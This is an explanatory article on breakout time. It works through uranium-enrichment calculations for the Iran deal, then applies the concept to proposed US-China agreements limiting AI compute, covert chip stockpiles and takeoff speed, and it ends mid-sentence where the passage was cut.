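# Breakout time for AI capabilities, and whether false alarms or missed violations cost more

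## Breakout time in nuclear arms control

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state would need, once it had decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one. The term became widely known through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which American officials used it to work out how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could keep. Researchers who study agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the idea to ask how long a state that secretly broke such an agreement would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether other states could find out and respond before then. Those other states could miss a real violation or accuse a state that had complied. The nuclear case is much better understood than the AI one, because physics fixes most of the quantities.

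### What breakout time counts

In April 2015 the White House defined Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would take to "acquire enough fissile material for one weapon". Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in Iran's case it means uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the useful isotope, U-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Most power reactors need around 5% U-235, while bomb designers prefer 93%, according to Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. A plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and passes it through long chains of centrifuges. Each centrifuge spins the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and removes a little of the U-238.

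Breakout time covers only the production of enough of this gas for one bomb. Iran would still have to convert the gas to a solid, shape a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the package to a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Estimates of how long these remaining steps would take have varied. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), reports that US intelligence estimated one year in 2015 and assumed that Iran could complete them while the centrifuges were running, so the whole project would also take about a year. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an estimate of "several months" without explaining the assumptions behind it.

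Breakout time also depends on how much material analysts count as enough for one bomb, since a smaller amount takes less time to produce with the same centrifuges. Analysts usually take the figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA defines one "significant quantity" as 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that this is a planning figure for the approximate amount at which one can no longer rule out a bomb, not the minimum a bomb requires. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses a figure half as large as the IAEA's. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume a core of 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and mention experts who think a skilled team could use 7 kg if it accepted a lower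 yield.

### The calculation

Two equations are enough. Let P be the mass of enriched product, F the mass of uranium fed in and T the mass of depleted waste, or "tails". Let p, f and t be the fractions of U-235 in each. No uranium disappears along the way, so the feed required is

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

and the tails are whatever remains, T = F − P. The effort of sorting the isotopes has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU):

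SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V assigns a value to uranium based on how thoroughly its isotopes are separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in. Dividing that work by the plant's yearly output of SWU gives the breakout time in years.

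Holdren calculates that making one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 separative work units (SWU), assuming tails of 0.3%, a typical choice. Starting from 5% enriched uranium takes 58 SWU, and starting from 60% takes 5.3. For uranium enriched to 3.67%, the highest level the 2015 deal with Iran allowed, the formula gives 72 SWU.

The table applies these figures to one significant quantity and two sets of machines. The first set is the 5,060 first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s) that the 2015 deal let Iran run, at the 0.8 SWU a year each had achieved in practice. The second is all the centrifuges Iran was operating in production at its two main plants in May 2025, which Lincy and Milhollin estimate at a total of about 47,000 SWU a year.

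| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s | Time with Iran's plants of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,230 kg | 5,420 SWU | 16 months | 6 weeks |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,930 SWU | just under 6 months | 15 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 140 SWU | 13 days | about 1 day |

These are theoretical minimums. A real plant loses time when operators rearrange the chains of centrifuges or when machines fail, and in the 60% case that lost time would probably exceed the time spent on enrichment.

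The table shows that most of the work of enrichment comes early. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 64% of the separative work needed to reach 93%, and enriching it to 60% takes 97%. Counting atoms helps explain why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. If we ignore the few of these that end up in the waste, the plant must remove about 809 atoms of U-238 to reach 3.67%, another 179 to reach 60%, and 4 more to reach 93%. A state that stockpiles partly enriched uranium has therefore already done much of the work of reaching 93%, and it can do so for a civilian reason, or at least with a civilian explanation.

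### The Iran deal and its one-year target

Before the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and enough low-enriched uranium for 8 to 10 bombs if enriched further. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* puts Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The agreement, which Iran signed with the United States and five other powers, was meant to lengthen this time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Iran could keep 6,104 installed centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%.

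Those limits work out to a breakout time of about a year. The permitted stock contained 202.8 kg of uranium (Congressional Research Service, 2025, citing the IAEA), a little over a quarter of the 740 kg in the table. Iran could have turned it into about 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium using about 530 SWU, but would have had to make the other 20 kg from natural uranium, using about 3,940 SWU. The 5,060 working centrifuges would have needed 13 months to do both. Switching on the idle centrifuges as well would have cut this to 11 months, plus the time to connect them. The two caps depend on each other. With the same centrifuges and an unlimited stock at 3.67%, Iran would have needed less than six months.

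The negotiators wrote only physical limits into the agreement, not an obligation to maintain a one-year breakout time. A State Department official described breakout to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" what the negotiators wanted. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but breakout time is an estimate that the parties could have argued about indefinitely.

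The United States left the deal in May 2018. US intelligence still estimated breakout time at about one year in January 2019, but Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits one at a time. According to Lincy and Milhollin's chronology, it enriched uranium above 3.67% in July 2019, went above the stockpile cap in August, dropped the limit on centrifuge numbers in January 2020, and reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. Breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it to be "probably less than one week". American officials also conceded that a return to the deal would no longer have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and that knowledge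 could not be removed the way uranium can be shipped abroad.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from February 2026. Nobody outside Iran can now state its breakout time with confidence. The IAEA believes that about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is still in the country, and Iran's foreign minister says it lies under rubble. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes. Inspectors have also not visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about that plant in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its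 report says* (2026).

Holdren shows how much breakout time depends on these unknowns. If Iran could reach a quarter of its stock of 60% enriched uranium and had 1% of its old centrifuges working, it could make weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. With neither, it would need far longer. According to sources cited by The Express Tribune (2026), US intelligence estimated before the June 2025 strikes that Iran would need three to six months to build a complete bomb, and after the strikes raised that estimate to between nine months and a year.

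### Covert production and timely warning

All the official breakout figures assume that the state uses facilities it has declared. Inspectors visit those sites, so other governments would soon notice this "open breakout". A state could instead enrich uranium at a hidden site and hope that nobody notices until it has finished, which nuclear writers sometimes call "sneak-out". US intelligence long considered sneak-out the more likely route for Iran. The one-year figure therefore measured the less likely route, and the deal relied on inspection rights and on monitoring the supply chain from the uranium mine onward to guard against sneak-out.

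A cheater has good reasons to prefer secrecy. An open dash for a bomb invites an attack on the plants it depends on, and Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has tried one with inspected material. They estimate that a secret plant with 3,000 second-generation centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in four months and for five in 20 months. It would need about 3,000 square metres of floor, the area of two ice-hockey rinks. With a later centrifuge model, the times fall to two and a half months and one year, and if Iran smuggled in some of its 60% enriched uranium, they fall to days or weeks. Better centrifuges therefore reduce both the time and the floor space needed. Iran had already built one plant of roughly this capacity in secret, at Fordow, which became public in 2009.

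Breakout time also depends on how many bombs the violator wants. The Arms Control Association thinks it highly improbable that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested weapon, so a calculation for one bomb understates how long a sensible violator would need. A defender may still want the one-bomb figure because it shows how soon things could go badly wrong.

A breakout time of one year is of little use if nobody checks for violations for two years. Arms controllers call the notice they need "timely warning", a phrase the US Congress put into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Before approving certain transfers of American-supplied fuel, officials had to consider whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive.

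The IAEA's version of breakout time starts from conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It puts this at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for its pure compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* uses the same standard. In its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA set timeliness goals, the longest it should take to notice that a significant quantity is missing: one month for material that is directly usable in a bomb, three months if that material is still inside irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for weapons-usable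 metal, so a thief who diverted the metal the day after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the detection deadline. However, the IAEA's conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, which will often be too pessimistic.

The IAEA also sets acceptable error rates in advance when it plans its checks on nuclear accounts. It limits the chance of a false alarm, a finding that material is missing when none is, to 5% or less. It aims for a 90% chance of catching a real diversion where it wants high assurance, and 20% where it accepts low assurance.

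Not every breach deserves the same alarm. Had Iran gone 10 kg of uranium over its stockpile cap while keeping every other limit, it would have shortened its breakout time by about four days. That is a violation, and perhaps a revealing one, but it has no military importance by itself. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the classic test in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Verification is good enough, on Nitze's account, if one side would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Put as a sum:

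detection delay < breakout time − time the response takes

Inspectors must find a violation and persuade their governments of it early enough to leave time for a response before breakout. If breakout takes twelve months and the response takes nine, they have three months. In mid-2025 Iran's breakout time was under a week, so a response that took a month to organise would have come too late even if inspectors had detected the violation on the first day.

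### Agreements to limit AI

No treaty limits advanced AI in this way, but several groups have worked out what one might contain. They usually start with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make. Most of these chips are in very large data centres that draw as much power as a town. An agreement could cap the compute used to train any one system, register and monitor the chips, and forbid some kinds of research. Governments would check compliance through sales records, intelligence, power use, inspections, monitoring equipment in data centres and interviews with researchers. Some proposals would also set the limits by a target breakout time, as the Iran negotiators did. The two most detailed plans are both built around the United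 States and China.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario running to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The group expects them to find 98.5% of the existing chips. The countries move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect, with monitoring technology that would take another year or two to develop. AI development continues under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives only in 2040. The plan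 assumes that each side will cheat if it can, and that a covert project would get its compute from the untraced 1.5% of chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants to halt AI development rather than manage its progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement for such a halt. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would immediately affect training at existing scales, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence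 or would make the agreement harder to verify. A US-China executive council would govern the coalition and could admit other states. Enforcement would range from export controls and sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and that progress in AI could make the limits less effective by the time they are adopted.

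The United States and China have agreed to much less so far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). As of early December 2026, the two countries have no binding agreement to limit chips, training or research, and neither has a right to inspect the other's data centres.

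## What breakout time means for AI

Breakout time for AI is how long a violator would need to get from what an agreement permits to the capability the agreement exists to prevent. To estimate it, an analyst has to define the starting point, the capability that counts as success and the violator's effort. The starting point consists of the models the violator may lawfully hold, the chips it has and published research methods. The effort is the compute and staff it commits, less whatever it gives up to stay hidden. The negotiators with Iran could put a number on each of these three inputs, but for AI the numbers still involve a good deal of guesswork.

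### How the parts combine

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries, and the model gives a compact way to see how the parts fit together. Simplified, its central equation is

speed of AI progress = productivity of the models in use × √(compute used for research)

The first factor accounts for the help AI models give to AI research. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan also assumes that speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Breakout time is how long a project moving at this speed takes to go from the starting line to the finishing line. A more capable permitted model therefore shortens breakout time in two ways, because the violator has less ground to cover and covers it faster.

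Under existing proposals, a violator would start at very different distances from a prohibited capability. MIRI's proposal would keep that distance large. Besides the limits on training runs described earlier, its *Summary* (2026) lists a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP and sets the threshold for regulated chip clusters at only 16 H100-equivalents. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a covert project would start closer. All AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the project could read the latest methods and would mainly lack chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on training compute alone would not keep the distance fixed, because developers would go on improving their data and algorithms.

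MIRI's researchers were using the phrase "breakout time" by May 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a list of research questions, uses it in two senses. One is the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, such as making an H100-class chip without foreign suppliers or building a secret data centre. The other is "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest" on dangerous AI. A state without suitable chips would have to carry out several of the prohibited activities before it could develop dangerous AI. Building the data centre may not be the slowest of these, since Finke cites a fastest completed build of around four months and a fastest planned build of 12 months for a centre drawing a gigawatt. The second sense also excludes preparation, so it would not count the time a state spent hiding chips before signing an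 agreement, even though its violation would in a sense have already begun.

According to Barnett and Scher, governments can lengthen breakout time. A drastic way would be to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. If no advanced chips were left, a violator would have to rebuild the industry, which would be slow and easy to detect. Governments could also discourage research on more efficient algorithms and on training spread across many sites, or have developers train existing models to refuse to help with dangerous AI research. It is less clear whether, without these measures, breakout time would shrink during a long halt. Better algorithms would make more of the world's existing hardware dangerous, but new ideas may become harder to find, especially for people without access to large computers. Barnett and Scher ask how long breakout time needs to be but don't give an answer.

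### A limit set by time

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of that month's summit between Trump and Xi, does give a number. It applies the method of the Iran deal to an AI pause. Under the proposal, governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, and set the permitted level low enough to keep that time above a target. The proposal's author thinks it would be wrong to define the limit by freezing every company at its present level, forbidding systems above some dangerous capability, or capping chips and training runs.

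Each new model speeds up work on the next. A system 80% of the way to a dangerous level of capability might harm nobody, but a violator who started from it could reach that level before anyone noticed. A limit set just below the dangerous level would therefore permit models that are safe in themselves but leave almost no time to catch a violator.

The target is an estimated breakout time of two to three years. Breakout is complete when AI reaches either full recursive self-improvement, in which it develops its own successors without human help, or the ability to carry out biological attacks on people. The author wants the true figure to be at least one year, but expects any estimate to be badly off. Aiming for three years and getting one would be tolerable, but aiming for one and getting four months would not. The author chose the one-year minimum because institutions move slowly (the leaders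 of many organisations hold their main meeting once a year), but concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary.

The author estimates that full recursive self-improvement was only one to two years away in September 2026. A target breakout time of two to three years would therefore require reversing some progress. The author suggests destroying the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This could set capabilities back only to the level of the best models that anyone can download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. Limits on chips could replace some of this rollback. The author guesses that a pause that permits GPT-6 and N chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips.

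The proposal would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, but it assumes some people will do that research anyway. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to one about 20% weaker. If someone released a forbidden model for anyone to download, the authority would cut the number of chips each holder could keep.

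Working backwards from the time needed seems right, and a large margin is sensible when the estimate is this poor. The proposal would work less well as a treaty. Unlike the caps in the Iran deal, this limit would change whenever the estimate of breakout time changed, and a government could be ordered to delete a very expensive model because of a leak in another country. Negotiators would probably have to turn the target into lists of models and numbers of chips, and revise these on agreed dates. Chip limits may also add less time than hoped. Under Gan's square-root assumption, halving a violator's research compute makes any stretch of progress take only about 40% longer, and doubling breakout time requires cutting compute by three quarters.

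### Where the finish lies

The September proposal names two endpoints for breakout, and a violator might reach them years apart, so the answer depends heavily on which one is used. One hypothetical violator is the lagging country in Gan's model. When both countries pause, its rival has AI that automates machine learning engineering, and its own models are six months behind. Before the pause, 81% of its progress came from methods that spread from the leader. At equal capability, its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. It breaks the agreement on the first day, while its rival stays paused throughout.

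Gan calculates that this country catches up with the frozen frontier after 12 months if its compute doubles every six months. The other figures in the table follow from the same equations. The last column covers the case where the violator's compute never grows, which may be closer to the situation of a covert project relying on hidden chips.

| Finishing line | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
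|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival's frozen frontier | 12 months | 15 months |
| Ahead by what the rival could have done in 6 months at full speed | 28 months | 6 years |
| Ahead by what the rival could have done in 12 months at full speed | 39 months | 12 years |
| AI that surpasses human scientists in every field | 48 months | 21 years |

Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the spread matters more than any single entry. Changing the point at which breakout counts as complete changes the estimated time fourfold in one column and about seventeenfold in the other. The violator catches up quickly because it can borrow from the leader's past work, but once ahead it must rely on its own much slower research.

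The choice of line also explains why two published figures only appear to conflict. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Gan's figure of 12 months is how long a country whose compute keeps growing would need to catch up.

Catching up with a rival's frontier is a simple definition of breakout, but it can be a poor guide to danger. If two countries start out equal, the first secret improvement puts the violator ahead, so breakout time is zero. The lagging country in the table, however, might gain little by pulling ahead. Gan finds that if its rival resumed work on schedule after 36 months, the rival would still be first to AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. Overtaking would then matter only if the violator could use its temporary lead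 before that date.

Defining breakout as a lead of a fixed number of months avoids a breakout time of zero, but someone has to choose the number. Months are also an awkward unit because a project running at full speed makes far more progress in a late month than in an early one.

AI that automates AI research could serve as the threshold for breakout. At that point AI progress begins to accelerate itself, and the threshold doesn't depend on what the rival has. Its weakness is that automation happens gradually. Current models already speed up the work of the people who build their successors, and two governments could disagree for a long time about whether AI research has been automated. If they sign an agreement late, AI might already have passed the threshold.

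People who mainly fear extinction measure breakout time to superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition makes the treaty's purpose clear, but no inspector could safely test a system against it. It also gives a comfortably long breakout time, during which a violator might pass several other points that its rivals would consider disastrous.

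A usable military capability is perhaps the endpoint closest to what governments worry about, but it is the hardest to define. A state could almost immediately use a program that breaks into enemy networks, while new weapons might need factories and testing. The threshold also depends on how strong everyone else is. A secret project with 100,000 chips might give little advantage in a world where licensed companies run vastly more, but it could be formidable in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Dismantling the industry, the most drastic way to lengthen the time to a dangerous model, could therefore lower the capability a violator needed for an advantage over its rivals.

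None of these lines suits every purpose. The automation of AI research looks like the most prudent line for deciding what to permit, because the time left after it is short and very hard to estimate. But it comes too early for judging whether a violator could dominate its rivals, and using it for that would make every covert project look more threatening than it is.

### How far the uranium comparison holds

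In one respect AI is easier to control than enrichment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Centrifuge parts usually have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Sixty enormous machines are easier for an inspector to trace than thousands of rotors. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* therefore recommends nuclear arms control as a model for AI governance, with red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, though it questions whether the comparison extends to enforcement.

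According to the September proposal, the main difference between uranium and AI is the shape of progress. It describes uranium enrichment as linear, because every pound takes the same work and having half of what a bomb needs does nothing to speed up the other half. This is true of weight, since twice as many kilograms at 93% take twice the work. But most of the work of reaching 93% is in the early stages of enrichment, so a government permitted to hold uranium at 60% is already close to weapons grade. That is much the same position the proposal warns about for AI.

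Breakout time is the remaining work divided by the speed of working. Iran's richer stockpile reduced the remaining work but didn't make its centrifuges spin faster. (Iran did learn to build better centrifuges, which is a slower kind of feedback.) A more capable AI both reduces the remaining work and speeds it up. In Gan's model, the leading country at full speed covers the first half of the distance from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists in about 15 months, and the second half in about three. Equations give exactly how much a richer uranium stockpile shortens breakout time, but for AI the effect depends on how much models help researchers, so an estimate can be wrong by a large factor in the final stretch.

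Chips are also already widespread. Iran had no bombs in 2015, and inspectors knew where its declared centrifuges were. An AI treaty would start with a huge stock of existing chips, and governments know where only some of them are. Barnett and Scher note that some may be in sensitive military sites or alongside ordinary computers. Nearly all of them have an innocent use, so a government can explain a large data centre, by pointing to its hospitals, banks and universities, more easily than it can explain enriching uranium to 60%.

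AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is approximate but rests on the physical fact that a bomb needs some minimum mass of nuclear material. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system requires, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is still a good rule for inspectors to enforce, but it doesn't mark the point at which a system becomes dangerous. It measures the work a developer puts in, as separative work does for enrichment.

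Finally, a thief can copy a model without removing the original. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that remains after a state ships some abroad, but even if they watch a company delete a model's weights, they may not know whether a copy exists elsewhere. Competitors can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training their own on its answers. The September proposal's author thinks this "distillation" quickly brings them to within one or two generations of the frontier. Of the differences from uranium, the ease of copying counts most against plans that rely on rolling capabilities back, because anyone who holds a single surviving copy can start again from the earlier capability level.

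### Takeoff, lead and detection delay

Writers on AI use several other measures of time that are easy to confuse with breakout time. One is takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves once it starts to automate AI research. People usually state it for a leading project with all the chips it can get. In Gan's model, such a project takes 18 months to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists. The lagging violator in the table spends a year catching up and then takes 36 months to make the same progress, even with its compute doubling every six months. A fast takeoff shortens breakout time, other things being equal, but a covert project with few chips could still be slow.

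A capability lead is the distance between two countries' best models, often stated in months. Finke takes the American lead over China to be around seven. It would be natural to suppose that China could then draw level with a paused United States in seven months, but that holds only under particular conditions. Suppose a follower's own research closes an amount a of the gap each month, while borrowing from the leader closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops with a gap of G, the follower needs

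T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to draw level. Borrowing slows as the gap closes, since there is less left to borrow, so a follower that depends on it takes longer than the nominal lead suggests. In Gan's fuller model, where research also speeds up, a six-month lead gives 12 months if the follower has relied mostly on borrowing and six if it has kept pace by its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4. The lead can also stay constant while breakout time falls. If both sides keep to the pause but go on adding chips, the 12 months becomes 5.7 after two years, although neither country's models have improved at all.

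Detection delay depends on the inspectors and intelligence agencies watching the violator, and on how long their governments take to believe them. The delay is often longer when breakout time is shorter. If a dangerous system needs a very large cluster, the cluster takes longer to assemble and is easier to find. An algorithm that lets a few hundred chips do the same job shortens the breakout and makes the site much easier to hide.

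## Estimates of how long an AI breakout would take

Published estimates of breakout time for AI run from more than a decade down to less than a day. The long estimates are for a covert project with a small stock of hidden chips, while the short ones are for an open breakout, in which a state uses its licensed data centres for forbidden research after years of filling them with new chips. Nearly all the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's Plan A or from critics who borrowed its assumptions, so they are less independent than they look.

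### How many chips a covert project might have

The AI Futures Project expects governments to trace 98.5% of chips, which would leave about 3 million H100-equivalents hidden out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In replies to readers, the group has used a smaller figure of about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

The two figures, 1.5% and 500,000 chips, do not match. In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of 200 million. The 1.5% therefore looks like a cautious upper bound, and 500,000 chips looks like the amount a project would divert if it did worse than the median.

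Some of the mismatch may also arise because *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5% to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. The remaining 1.5% would be 3 million chips in the first case and 240,000 in the second. The second figure assumes that China would hold about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, an estimate from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan by the researcher Tom Davidson. Breakout time depends a good deal on which figure applies.

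Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips already escape official notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) reaching China in violation of American export controls through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so on the median estimate more than half left no public trace. An AI treaty would give inspectors far better access than customs officers have now, so the comparison probably overstates what a state could hide under one, but a hidden stock of 500,000 chips is not far-fetched.

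The cost would not deter a large state either. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses a price of one dollar for about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second of H100 computing. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so each costs around $45,000, and half a million would cost about $23 billion. As a share of its economy, the United States spent about five times as much in the peak year of the Manhattan Project.

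### Why one training run is not a breakout

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the speed of the chips:

time = operations / (number of chips × 10^15 per second × utilisation)

MIRI's draft agreement would leave at most 16 H100 chips unmonitored in one place. On that many chips, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about as large as any known run in 2025, would take about 1,980 years. On 500,000 H100s, it would take 23 days. Both figures assume 50% utilisation, meaning that developers achieve half of the chips' top speed in practice.

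A covert project of that size would probably take more than a month to break out, because a single run of this kind would only reproduce a model like those that companies already had in 2025, and those gave nobody a decisive strategic advantage. To go further, researchers have to try new designs, training data and training methods. Most of these attempts fail, and the ones that work at small scale have to be repeated at larger scale, where some of them fail too. Once the project's models are good enough to do research themselves, running them takes chips that the experiments also need.

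In a year, 500,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could do about 16 runs of this size, or their equivalent in smaller experiments. A company with 30 times as many chips could do more than 450, so the covert project has to be much more selective about what it tries.

AI 2027, an earlier fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, allows a rough check on how much computing the whole effort might take. In it, a leading company builds a superintelligent system called Agent-5. A reader in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that Agent-5 took 4 × 10^28 operations. At 30% utilisation, half a million H100s would need eight and a half years to perform that many. This is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's own estimate of more than a decade, although the two scenarios come from largely the same people.

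### How long takeoff lasts with plenty of chips

Any estimate for a poorly equipped violator starts from how fast a well-equipped developer would go. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, written for AI 2027, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones, including an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher and an AI researcher vastly better than any human. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long humans would need to cross it by improving software without AI help, then shortens that time based on how much AI at each milestone would speed up research. If a gap would take humans ten years and AI makes research 20 times faster throughout, crossing it takes six months.

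Both numbers are hard to estimate, and the speed-up may be harder because nobody has seen AI at these levels do research. Takeoff forecasts from the group's newer AI Futures Model have medians of 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so a planner who uses only the medians would miss most of the disagreement. Even the forecast with the lowest 90th percentile leaves a one in ten chance that takeoff lasts more than 3.6 years.

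Much of it concerns bottlenecks. AI can add to the number of researchers almost without limit, but it cannot add to the chips they share. Suppose AI does a fraction s of research work k times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole speeds up less than fivefold. Some argue that waiting for experiments to finish is the part that doesn't speed up, so takeoff stays slow until somebody builds more data centres. Others reply that the mix of thought and computing in research isn't fixed, because researchers who think much faster can pick better experiments, run them at smaller scale and learn more from each. The dispute is over how far a great deal more thought can replace experiments. Past research is a poor guide to this because thought and experiments grew together.

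AI has become much better at coding, which is a large part of AI research. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than it expected, and that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. The argument over bottlenecks remains unsettled, because writing code faster does not add chips to run it on.

In the same update, Kokotajlo shortened the tasks he thinks AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it can fully automate coding. After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he reduced them from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. The change matters for breakout because Plan A assumes a deal that begins about a year before coding is automated, and the group says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later.

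### More than a decade on hidden chips

One reader of Plan A calculated that its covert project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, while companies in an unrestrained race would reach it in 2031. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years for what looked like one year of work, especially when it could read everyone else's research. The group replied that the project would have far too few chips.

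How long an AI breakout would take depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing part of takeoff, take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because a project with fewer chips drops its least promising experiments first.

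A comment from the Plan A team in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* limits a covert project to about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If each tenfold cut slows research by a factor k, a project with r times less compute is slower by

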